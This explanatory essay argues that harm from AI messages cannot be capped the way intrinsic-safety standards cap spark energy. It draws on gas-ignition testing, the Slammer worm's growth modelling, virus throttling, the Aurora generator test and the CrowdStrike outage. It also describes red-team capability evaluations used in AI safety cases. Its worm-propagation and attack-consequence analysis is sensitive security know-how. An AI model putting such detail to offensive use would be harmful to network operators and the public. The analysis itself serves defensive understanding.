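# Why informational harms from AI lack a conserved quantity that can be capped

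## What an energy limit does, and the claim that information has no equivalent

Engineers make many physical devices safe with an energy cap, a limit on the energy a device can store or release, set below the amount that causes harm. The circuit in a gas detector, for instance, may hold so little electrical energy that no spark from it can light the surrounding gas, whichever wire breaks. Designers don't need a complete list of the ways the device might fail, because any fault, including one no engineer has thought of, can release only that small amount of energy.

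Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, write software and run errands on computers mainly produce messages, some of which can help to cause harm. The argument is that a cap on these messages would not limit harm the way the cap on the gas detector does, because a message of a few bytes can lead people or machines to do great harm with energy, money and equipment they already have. This leaves open whether AI can be made safe by other means.

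### Why a list of hazards runs out

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and use "risk" for the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define the terms this way in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed methods from older industries. The main method they have borrowed is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

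*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assumes a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for such a system, the objective is to keep the probability that it causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. That objective covers every route to such an event, including routes nobody has listed.

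One common way for a developer to show this is to argue that the AI is not capable enough to do such harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) draws up strategies that users or the AI itself might follow to cause a catastrophe. The team designs test tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to manage, then shows that the AI fails the tasks even after extra training on them. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, particularly as users keep wrapping AI models in new software that makes them more capable. Their solution is to claim that the red team is about as inventive as the bad actors. That may be true, but it is a claim about the testers, and it can stop being true when someone has a new idea.

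Older industries identify hazards systematically. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each quantity in a process, such as flow or pressure, and ask what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. This suits a chemical plant because a plant has a countable set of quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that general-purpose AI strains such techniques, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems. It also relays a warning that ready-made catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. In practice, developers may do even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's safety policy 0% on identifying unknown risks because the policy had no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. This is only one policy, so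 it doesn't show how common the gap is.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a theoretical version of this complaint about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or making payments. It argues that once a language model can use a computer and an external memory, no general procedure can decide or certify afterwards that the combination is safe. The reasoning is similar to that of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can settle, for every other program, any interesting question about how that program behaves. Such a theorem has limited practical significance because it covers all possible agents at once and treats them as having unbounded resources. Real agents have finite resources, and the paper also examines which of its results hold under finite constraints. A particular agent that is tightly confined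 might still be provably safe.

This makes a hazard-agnostic measure attractive, meaning a safeguard intended to work whichever hazard arises, including hazards nobody listed. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, pointed out that airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives in crashes that begin with a drunk, inexperienced or suicidal driver, a blowout, a brake failure or an icy road. The engineer who installs a guardrail does not need to know which of these will cause a crash.

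### Injury as a transfer of energy

The guardrail works on all of those crashes because they do damage in the same way. Baker and Haddon looked for the agent of injury, as doctors look for the agent of a disease. For most injuries from vehicles, falls and weapons, they identified it as mechanical energy. Heat is the agent in burns, electrical energy in electrocutions, and ionizing radiation in radiation damage. They counted poisoning and drowning as close parallels, but not as energy damage proper. The psychologist James Gibson had proposed much the same account in the early 1960s, and Baker and Haddon credited Hugh De Haven, who had studied how people survive long falls, as the first to treat injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy. Runyan and Baker write in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that damage results when energy reaches the body in quantities or at rates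 that it cannot withstand.

The words "or at rates" matter because harm depends on how quickly energy arrives as well as on how much there is. Baker and Haddon cite John Stapp, who, while strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. That works out to about 40,000 joules for each kilogram of his body. A fall from 150 feet, the upper end of the falls whose survivors De Haven studied, involves at most about 450 joules per kilogram but would kill most people. A large amount of energy is therefore not always harmful, but an energy cap relies only on a small enough amount being harmless however abruptly it arrives.

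Haddon turned the principle into a list of strategies. One can decline to produce the energy at all, reduce the amount, prevent or slow its release, keep people away from it, make people more resistant, or treat the injured quickly. An energy cap belongs near the top of this list, and it is unusually easy to verify because energy is conserved. Whatever a device gives out it must first have stored or drawn from its supply. If it starts with stored energy $E_0$ and its supply can deliver at most a power $P_{max}$, then after a time $t$ it can have released no more than

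$$E_{out} \le E_0 + P_{max}\,t.$$

No fault inside the device can break this inequality. The engineer has to establish two numbers, and can leave the inventory of faults unfinished.

The inequality does not cover energy already stored outside the device. A spark that ignites a cloud of gas releases vastly more energy than the spark contained, and the extra energy comes from the gas. Small causes can therefore have large effects outside information too, so the large effects of a short message do not by themselves show that messages cannot be capped. An energy limit still works for the gas detector because ignition requires a minimum spark energy. Experimenters can measure that minimum for each gas, and the designer keeps any spark below it.

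### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies the role of software in accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she observed that the most common models of accidents assume they involve an uncontrolled release of energy or interference with its normal flow. She thought this assumption was becoming outdated because people had come to depend on information systems, and missing or incorrect information could now lead to unacceptable physical, scientific or financial losses.

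An accident in Leveson's paper shows what she meant. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed R into the flight computer instead of all four letters, but R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The wrong entry took no more energy to type than the right one. The destructive energy came from the aircraft's fuel, speed and altitude, which were all normal for a flight. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request for Rozo became an R, from a hurried crew to the lack of a single international standard for navigation databases, and none of them involves too much of any quantity.

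In a later column in *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson writes that software cannot catch fire or explode. It "simply releases bits", which can serve as a control signal to something that does have energy. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. She concludes that nobody can establish anything about safety by studying software apart from the physical process it controls.

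The same column concedes that inflicting physical harm usually still takes physical energy, so if one can identify the machine that would do the harm, one can cap it. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes this for robots, with hardware limits on speed, force and reach that hold whatever the software does. The comparison is with a circuit breaker, which trips on current and cannot be argued out of it. This seems right, but it depends on knowing which machine to limit. A robot arm has a fixed body, whereas text from a general-purpose AI can go to anyone and may end up influencing a laboratory, a power station's control room or a bank. Some of the resulting harms, such as fraud, involve no dangerous release of energy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety researcher's reply to an international report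 on AI, similarly argues that AI models cannot be safe in isolation, and that making a system more general pushes it into more complex settings with hazards of their own.

### Harm by message

Informational harm is harm that a message causes through what people or machines do after receiving it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately leaves out false information and commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. Informational harm has to include both, because an AI system can produce falsehoods and commands as easily as truths.

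A message can do harm by enabling a person, instructing a machine or persuading someone. Bostrom studied enabling most closely, and his examples suggest that a message's length is a poor measure of its danger. He calls the risk from specific material, such as the long genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without any details, because just knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible would help a capable team decide to build one. That knowledge is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. He also describes an attention hazard, in which a message points to facts that are already public and so saves an adversary a long search. Even silence can be informative, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable.

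Instruction works on machines, which execute it without evaluating it. A 376-byte worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) spread without anyone's agreement. Persuasion works on people, who can refuse, and it doesn't require true information. Bostrom's example of what he was leaving out is a false report that a cancer-causing drug is safe. The dictator's order falls between the two, since soldiers usually obey but can refuse.

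Information also lacks the conservation that made the energy sum simple. A battery that gives up a joule has one joule less, but someone who sends a file still has it, and both sender and recipient can send it again at almost no cost. Downstream amplification is the growth of a message's effect after it leaves its source, through copying, obedience or resources already in place. Nothing that could be measured at the source limits this growth.

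### Three tests for a cap

It is tempting to stop there and say that energy can be capped because it is conserved and information cannot because it is not. That is too quick. The daily limit on a painkiller is a perfectly good cap, and the liver destroys the drug within hours. The limit works because doctors know a dose below which healthy adults come to no harm, because doses taken on the same day add up, and because anyone can count tablets. A useful cap on any quantity needs those same properties, which can be put as tests:

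- The threshold test: is there a known amount below which harm cannot occur, or a known maximum of harm per unit?
- The addition test: do amounts from many sources and occasions add up, so that a total can be limited?
- The metering test: can the quantity be measured and stopped without understanding what a message means?

Energy passes all of these tests, but conservation explains only why it passes the second. Being physical doesn't make a hazard suitable for a cap either. Ziosi and colleagues give high voltage and pathogens as examples of hazards with an inherent capacity to harm. A cap works well for voltage, but a limit on how many grams of a pathogen a laboratory may ship would give little protection, because the pathogen multiplies in its host.

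The strongest form of the argument about AI applies these tests to the obvious quantity, the number of bytes in an AI's output. Bytes pass the metering test because a machine can count them without understanding them. They fail the threshold test because the harm from a message depends on who receives it and what that recipient can already do. A one-word confirmation is worthless to most people but might be the last thing someone needs to cause harm. (Zero output passes trivially, so the threshold must allow some useful amount of output.) Bytes also fail the addition test because the harms do not add up the way the bytes do. Two halves of a recipe may be useless apart and dangerous together, while a second copy of the recipe adds nothing for someone who has the first.

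A cap on something closer to the harm, such as "dangerous knowledge conveyed", fails the metering test. To measure dangerous knowledge, a person or program has to understand the message and judge what its recipient might do with it. That judgment requires a list of hazards, which the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

No published text appears to make this whole argument about AI under a single name. One has to assemble it from injury research, from Leveson's work and from the philosophy of information. Young comes nearest, with a formal reason for distrusting any written definition of harm. Let $O$ be the true facts about what counts as harmful, let $I$ be the specification that an AI system works from, and let $H(O)$ be the total uncertainty about $O$. Young's claim is that

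$$I(O;I) < H(O),$$

where the left side is the information that the specification carries about the truth. In words, the specification always leaves something out. The standard theorem that Young cites gives only "at most", however. The strict inequality comes from the further premise that harm is ambiguous and external to the system in a way that no finite specification captures, and a critic who doubts the premise has no reason to accept the conclusion. The result also has no bearing on how much harm hides in the gap.

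*Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, a forum post, instead stresses a similarity with energy. It likens the weights of a large model (the numbers it learned in training) to a boulder on a hillside, because both are arrangements very unlikely to arise by chance and both have a latent capacity to do work. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't provide a cap. A boulder's mass and height determine the most energy it can release by rolling down, and it rolls only once. No comparable formula gives the most harm a set of weights can do, and the weights can be used repeatedly without being depleted.

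A comment by Troynikov on the forum LessWrong suggests that safety engineering should limit computing power or electricity. He reasons that we may not be able to predict what steps a very capable AI would take to build a business empire, but we can know something about the physical resources it would need to run. Computing power and electricity can both be metered and added up, so his proposal does well on the addition and metering tests. The threshold is still an open question, because we don't know how much computing is too little to do serious harm. Such a limit may turn out to be a partial analogue, meaning a limit on something other than energy that passes the three tests for some harms but not all.

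## A circuit that cannot ignite gas

Engineers call the gas detector's protection intrinsic safety. It keeps the electrical energy in the device, and in any wiring that runs through the gas, too low for a spark or a hot component to ignite the gas. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the rules, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2008) reproduces their 2006 edition unchanged. Motors and lights need too much power to work within these limits, so engineers mostly use intrinsic safety for sensors, radios and control circuits.

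### Finding the threshold

The minimum ignition energy of a gas is the smallest spark energy that ignites its most easily ignited mixture with air. Experimenters find it by discharging a capacitor (a component that stores electrical energy) through mixtures with different amounts of gas, because too little or too much makes the mixture harder to light. Textbook values range from about 20 microjoules (millionths of a joule) for hydrogen to about 300 for methane. Twenty microjoules would lift an apple about a fiftieth of a millimetre.

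The standard sorts gases into groups, each with one test gas. Group I covers mines, where the gas is methane. Group II covers everywhere else, and its subgroups IIA, IIB and IIC use propane, ethylene and hydrogen respectively. Hydrogen is the easiest of these to ignite, so a circuit that can't ignite hydrogen can't ignite the others either.

Testers fill a small chamber with the most easily ignited mixture of gas and air, which is 8.3% gas for methane and 21% for hydrogen. Inside, four thin tungsten wires sweep across a slotted cadmium disc, making and breaking the circuit under test. A direct-current circuit must run for 400 revolutions, about five minutes, without igniting the gas. To make sure the apparatus works, before each series the testers connect a coil carrying a known current and check that it ignites the gas within 440 revolutions. The current is 30 milliamps for hydrogen and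 110 milliamps for methane.

The ignition threshold is not exact because the sensitivity of the test apparatus varies. A circuit that passes on paper, by comparison with curves from many earlier tests, may still ignite the gas in the chamber. Designers therefore apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the current or voltage, rather than to the energy. Since the energy in a coil rises with the square of the current, 1.5 times the current means 2.25 times the energy.

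One of the standard's worked examples shows the calculation. A 20-volt battery, which might reach 22 volts when fresh, feeds a circuit through a 300-ohm resistor. The most current it can deliver into a short circuit is 22/300 amps, or 73 milliamps. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 110 milliamps. At 22 volts it takes 337 milliamps to ignite hydrogen, so the supply is safe. Connecting a 100-millihenry coil brings the design much closer to the limit, because a coil stores energy and releases it when a wire breaks. The current through the coil is 15.7 milliamps, or 23.6 with the safety factor, against an igniting current of 28. The energy in the coil at that igniting current is

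$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}LI^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.028^2 \approx 39\ \text{microjoules},$$

which agrees with the 40 microjoules that the standard gives for hydrogen and coils over much of their range.

### Which faults the designer still has to consider

The supply in the example would no longer be safe if the resistor failed and let the full current through. The standard lets designers treat certain components, including a suitably built resistor, as "infallible", meaning that dangerous kinds of failure are so improbable that the assessment can ignore them. The energy cap therefore does depend on a list of faults, but the list is short and covers a few simple parts.

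For the rest of the circuit, designers assume that all parts that don't meet the construction rules fail at once, in whatever way is most dangerous. At the highest level of protection, the circuit must also stay safe after any two faults in parts that do meet the rules. Designers also assume that an integrated circuit can fail with any combination of its pins connected or disconnected. They don't have to estimate how likely these failures are. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2026), a certification company's summary of the newest edition, lists as a major change the clarification that semiconductor assessments can't be based on failure rates.

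### The limits in microjoules

Some power supplies contain a crowbar, a device that short-circuits the supply when its voltage gets too high. Before the crowbar acts, some energy reaches the part of the circuit in the gas. The 2006 edition limits this energy to 20 microjoules for the hydrogen group, 80 for ethylene, 160 for propane and 260 for methane. Testers calculate it from oscilloscope readings by multiplying voltage by current and adding up the result over the duration of the surge.

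These four figures may be out of date. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023) replaced a 2011 edition, and the foreword to the Indian version, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024), lists the changes. "Let-through energy" is now called "transient energy", and designers who limit current with controlled semiconductors must now consider both the steady state and the brief surge. The foreword's entry for this change gives no microjoule values, so it doesn't show whether the 2006 limits still apply.

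A capacitor shows how the energy limits relate to an actual component. The energy it stores is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}CV^2,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance and $V$ the voltage across it. At 24 volts, a capacitor of 0.069 microfarads stores 20 microjoules, the crowbar limit for hydrogen. One might expect the standard to forbid anything larger, but it allows considerably more. One of its sample labels describes a 24-volt supply for the methane group that can safely feed up to 4.6 microfarads. Such a capacitor stores about 1,300 microjoules, or five times the crowbar limit for methane. The same holds for every group in the standard's table of permitted capacitance. The row for 24.6 volts, with the safety factor of 1.5 included, works out as follows.

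| Group and test gas | Crowbar limit (microjoules) | Permitted capacitance at 24.6 V (microfarads) | Energy it stores (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, methane | 260 | 4.40 | 1,330 |
| IIA, propane | 160 | 3.12 | 940 |
| IIB, ethylene | 80 | 0.87 | 260 |
| IIC, hydrogen | 20 | 0.116 | 35 |

The main reason is that the crowbar limit applies to the energy the supply delivers, whereas ½CV² is the energy the capacitor holds, and only part of that stored energy heats the gas. For example, a 10-microfarad capacitor at 30 volts fails the assessment for methane but passes with a 5.6-ohm infallible resistor in series, although it still stores the same 4,500 microjoules. The resistor turns some of that energy into heat inside the circuit and slows the release of the rest.

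The limit on stored energy also depends on voltage. For hydrogen, without any safety factor, the capacitance in the table corresponds to about 1,000 microjoules at 10 volts, 600 at 12 volts, 130 at 24.6 volts and 100 at 29.5 volts. A low-voltage spark probably wastes more of its energy because it can only cross a tiny gap, and the metal contacts on either side absorb the heat. A designer who kept ½CV² under 20 microjoules at 24 volts would be on the safe side, but would give up capacitance for no benefit.

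So the threshold is a set of measured curves rather than one number per gas. This makes the arithmetic harder, but the method still works because anyone with the right apparatus can measure the curves, and they don't change from year to year.

### The spark and the explosion

The energy cap in intrinsic safety works by keeping sparks too weak to ignite the gas. Once the gas ignites, the energy released depends on the amount of gas, not the strength of the spark. A cubic metre of methane and air at the test concentration contains 0.083 cubic metres of methane, which releases about 3 megajoules when it burns, enough to bring nine litres of water to the boil. That is about ten billion times the 260 microjoules in the crowbar limit. A spark ten times stronger than necessary would ignite the same gas and release the same 3 megajoules. Halving a spark that is well over the threshold would therefore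 not reduce the explosion, though halving the amount of gas would halve it.

Intrinsic safety works despite this disproportion because experimenters know the ignition threshold for the most easily ignited mixture of gas and air. They could find that mixture by varying one quantity, the proportion of gas, from too little to burn to too much. An equivalent test for messages would need the most susceptible recipient, but recipients differ in what they know, own and want, so experimenters can't find that person by varying a single quantity.

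Sparks also differ from messages in that the effects of weak ones don't accumulate. A spark too weak to ignite the gas leaves it unchanged, whereas a person who reads a harmless fragment of a recipe still has it when the next fragment arrives. A refinery can therefore install a thousand intrinsically safe sensors without working out their total energy. Designers only need to combine energies within connected circuits. Under the 2006 edition, if a circuit contains substantial capacitance and substantial inductance (the property that lets a coil store energy), each may be at most half of what the tables would allow it alone.

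### Limits where harm grows with the amount

Many other limits work because harm grows with the quantity they cap. A car's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 1,500-kilogram car carries about 145 kilojoules at 50 kilometres per hour and about 52 at 30. A pedestrian can still die at the lower speed, but a speed limit is worthwhile because each reduction in speed removes some of the harm.

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, made the same point about dangerous chemicals in the 1970s with the phrase "what you don't have, can't leak". Plants often held large stocks of toxic or flammable material as a buffer between stages of a process, and Kletz urged designers to shrink the stocks as well as add alarms and valves. If a site stores a quantity $Q$ of a poison and the smallest fatal dose is $d$, a leak can kill at most $Q/d$ people. The true number would be far lower, since most of the poison would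 reach nobody, but the bound holds whether the leak is caused by a corroded pipe, a careless operator or an earthquake. In terms of the threshold test, the poison has a known maximum harm per unit.

These limits fail differently from the limit on a spark. A driver who exceeds a speed limit by 10% has 21% more kinetic energy, which is worse but not disastrously so, while a circuit that exceeds the ignition threshold by 10% may set off a full explosion. But a speed limit or a limit on stocks never brings the harm to zero, and people can weaken it by splitting the quantity up. A factory that replaces one large tank with daily deliveries may move some of the danger onto the road.

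Harm from a message usually resembles the explosion, so shortening messages would not reduce it step by step as lowering a speed limit does.

### When the threshold moves

The spark limit depends entirely on its threshold, so anything that lowers the threshold, such as extra oxygen, can defeat the limit without any fault in the device. Under the 2006 edition, testers can use this effect to obtain a safety factor of 1.5 without changing the circuit. For hydrogen, one permitted test mixture is 30% hydrogen, 53% air and 17% added oxygen. The calibration current falls from 30 milliamps to 20, and the energy in the coil from about 43 microjoules to 19. A circuit that only just met its safety factor in ordinary air would have no margin left in that mixture. The standard applies only to stated atmospheric conditions, so the limit can't be relied on in a hospital or steelworks where oxygen leaks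 into the air.

A more surprising failure involves gas detectors. Some use a catalytic sensor, which detects gas by the heat it gives off as it burns on a small treated surface. Ineris (2025), the French national institute for industrial risks, reports that such sensors have been shown to ignite hydrogen without any electrical stimulus. The 2023 edition therefore excludes the protection of catalytic elements in hydrogen. The heat came from hydrogen reacting on the sensor, so the gas ignited even though the circuit stayed within its energy cap. Such a cap guards against unlisted faults only when they act through the energy it limits.

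Even a working cap occasionally needs its measurement rules clarified. Under the 2023 rules, engineers count transient energy only while the voltage or current is above its steady-state limit. With some loads, the voltage can be above that limit at one point in the supply and below it at the output, so IEC (2025) published an interpretation to settle when the counting starts and ends. This question doesn't threaten the metering test, because engineers can answer it without knowing what the device is for.

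### Machines that receive bad instructions

The best use of an energy cap against harmful messages is to put it on the machine that receives them. Young proposes bounding a robot's speed, force and reach in hardware, and gives a reason for not relying on the robot's own judgment. Suppose an AI's rules contain ambiguous terms, and it must check its understanding by finding a reading that satisfies all the rules at once. Young reports a proof that even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Any system that decides fast must then be using shortcuts. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't tell us how often a robot would misread an ordinary instruction. A hardware limit avoids the problem because it requires no interpretation.

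The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested design. Young's plans include examining existing robots to learn which of their safety limits are physical and which exist only in software. This seems the right place to start, because an update or an intruder can remove a software limit.

A hardware limit on force also covers only the harm the robot does with its own body. A finger too weak to bruise anyone can still press a switch. Any harm that results is triggered, so the useful limit belongs on whatever the switch controls.

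Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, works on that side of the problem. In its 2007 Aurora test, a program destroyed a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the electricity grid. The commands were tiny, and the damage came from the forces between the generator and the grid. The laboratory later developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which starts from the physical outcomes a plant could not tolerate and assumes that a determined attacker will get into the computers. Engineers then look for changes to the equipment that make those outcomes impossible or much milder, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure or a protective relay with no software to attack.

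This approach is the nearest thing to intrinsic safety for harm that begins with a message. Engineers must list the outcomes they can't tolerate, but they don't need to list the ways an attacker might get in or judge whether a given command is malicious. For one generator or chemical plant, the list of outcomes may be short, and the operators already know most of it. The approach helps less with a message that could go to any plant, or to a person.

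An intrinsically safe gas detector has both kinds of problem. Its designers assumed that its chips might fail in any combination, so an attacker who took over its software should not be able to make it ignite the gas. The attacker could still make it report clean air. A miner who believed the reading might then start a machine that is not intrinsically safe, which could ignite the gas.

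## A 376-byte computer worm

A miner can doubt a gas detector's reading, but most computers execute the instructions they receive without evaluating them. On 25 January 2003, shortly before 05:30 UTC, a worm called Slammer (or Sapphire) began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that let a single incoming message take control of the machine. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many owners had not installed it.

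In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from networks that log traffic to blocks of Internet addresses. The worm chose its targets at random, so the number of copies reaching those blocks indicated the total. Its code was 376 bytes long, about the length of sixty words of English, or 404 bytes with the addressing information. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes they were sending over 55 million copies a second, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from contacting the monitored networks.

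### How the worm grew

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had worked out the growth model a year earlier from Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001. Let $N$ be the number of vulnerable machines and $a$ the fraction already infected. Let $K$ be the number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected.

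At any moment there are $Na$ infected machines. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines it already has, so only a share $1-a$ of its finds are new. The number of new infections in a short time $dt$ is therefore

$$N\,da = (Na)\,K\,(1-a)\,dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a).$$

While $a$ is small, $1-a$ is close to 1 and the infected population doubles every $\ln 2 / K$. Sixteen doublings at 8.5 seconds each turn one infected machine into 65,536 in less than two and a half minutes. Growth slows as uninfected machines run out. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases.

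Moore and colleagues estimate that each machine initially infected about seven others per minute, and treat this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. In the equation, however, a $K$ of seven per minute gives a doubling time of about six seconds. They seem to have divided sixty seconds by seven, which gives the average time one machine takes to find a victim. The population doubles sooner because new victims start infecting others straight away. Either the rate or the doubling time is a little off, but both leave very little time to respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and others on the same team, puts the time available at 30 seconds to a minute.

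### Why a shorter message spread faster

The value of $K$ is the number of copies a machine can send per second, multiplied by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. The Internet had $2^{32}$ addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If the machine's link carries $B$ bits per second and each copy is $L$ bytes long, then

$$K = \frac{B}{8L} \times \frac{N}{2^{32}}.$$

Early in the outbreak, infected machines sent about 4,000 copies a second on average. That rate and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds imply about 87,500 vulnerable machines, which is consistent with a count of 74,856 that missed some machines.

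The longer a worm like Slammer is, the fewer copies a machine can send each second. According to Weaver and colleagues, a machine with a 1-megabit upload link sent 280 copies a second and one with a 100-megabit link sent 28,000. On the same links, a worm ten times as long would have sent a tenth as many copies and doubled every 85 seconds. Code Red was about ten times as long, but it was slower mainly because it had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply. It made only about six attempts a second and took 37 minutes to double. Slammer could spread in a single packet that needed no reply, partly because it was so short.

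An energy cap relies on smaller amounts being safer. A shorter version of Slammer would have spread faster, as long as the code still worked. A longer worm might eventually have infected much the same machines, but it would have given engineers more time to stop it. A limit of 375 bytes per message would have blocked Slammer, but it would also have blocked most emails and let through a worm that exploited some other flaw in fewer bytes.

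### What supplied the harm

Slammer contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own sites' connections. The emergency services in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and airlines cancelled flights. At its peak, the worm sent 55 million 404-byte copies of itself every second, or about 22 gigabytes. Its author supplied only the first 404 bytes. The rest came from tens of thousands of machines with the same flaw, using their owners' electricity and bandwidth, much as the energy of an explosion set off by a spark comes from the gas around it.

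Removing the fuel can therefore make an outbreak smaller, as ventilation does in a mine. Code Red stopped spreading by design on the evening of 19 July 2001 and resumed on 1 August with the same code, but $K$ had fallen from 1.8 per hour to 0.7. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. Unlike ventilation, which protects against every spark, a patch protects only against a flaw that someone has found.

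Many sites began to filter the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, filtering it might have done more harm than the worm.

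### Limiting contact with new machines

A limit on contacts works better than a limit on bytes. Matthew Williamson, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an uninfected computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, while an infected one contacts as many different machines as it can. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that uses this difference. It keeps a list of five recent destinations and lets messages to them through immediately. Once the list is full, attempts to reach any other machine join a queue, and the program releases one destination from the queue each second. If 100 attempts are waiting, it blocks all further connections.

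The throttle passes the metering test because it counts destinations, regardless of what a message means, so it can stop a worm that nobody has seen before. When Twycross and Williamson tried it on Slammer, the queue filled in 0.02 seconds and no copies got out. The throttle took 5.4 seconds to stop a slower test worm, which made 20 attempts a second and made five connections.

A worm that contacted fewer than one new machine per second would never fill the queue. But with 75,000 vulnerable machines and one attempt per second, the equation gives a doubling time of about 11 hours. The worm would need about a week to reach most of them, which is long enough for engineers to notice it and for many owners to install a patch.

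This assumes that every machine has a throttle. A throttle protects other people's computers but doesn't keep a worm out of the owner's, so owners have little selfish reason to install one. If a fraction $q$ of the vulnerable machines had perfect throttles, the growth rate would fall from $K$ to $K(1-q)$. Slammer's doubling time would have been 17 seconds with half the machines throttled and 85 seconds with 90% throttled, still too fast for people to respond. Twycross and Williamson saw something similar in a network of 16 machines infected with another worm, Nimda. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With three quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the time it had previously taken to reach all 16, and with all of them throttled it didn't spread.

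Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, propose limiting the total number of machines that each computer may contact over several weeks, however fast it contacts them. If an infected machine makes $M$ random attempts, each with a probability $p = N/2^{32}$ of finding one of $N$ vulnerable machines, it infects $Mp$ others on average. If this average, called the reproduction number, is at most 1, the outbreak is certain to end. For Slammer, assuming 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit can be as high as 35,791 attempts, which Sellke and colleagues expect to be far more than ordinary use requires.

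This threshold is real and can be enforced without recognising the worm. It is a good partial analogue of an energy cap, but it depends on how many of the recipients are vulnerable. If ten million machines shared a flaw, the limit would fall to about 430 contacts. The figure also holds only if the worm picks addresses at random. Staniford and colleagues describe a worm whose author collects a list of likely targets beforehand, of which perhaps 10 to 20% are vulnerable. Within that list the limit would be five to ten contacts, too few for most computers to do their normal work.

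### A faulty update with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled far more machines than Slammer, which was designed to spread, had infected. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and receives descriptions of new attack methods through configuration files. The company updates these files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details*.

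CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between one kind of file, which could refer to 21 input values, and the software, which supplied only 20. For months this had no effect because every file had a wildcard (a symbol that matches anything) in the 21st position, so the software never needed the missing value. The file of 19 July required a specific match there, so the software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

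CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, and that no cyberattack was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) dates the release to 18 July, which is correct in Pacific time. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. This is more than a hundred times the number of machines that Slammer is known to have infected. CrowdStrike measured recovery by the number of its Windows sensors online relative to before the update, which had reached about 99% by 29 July.

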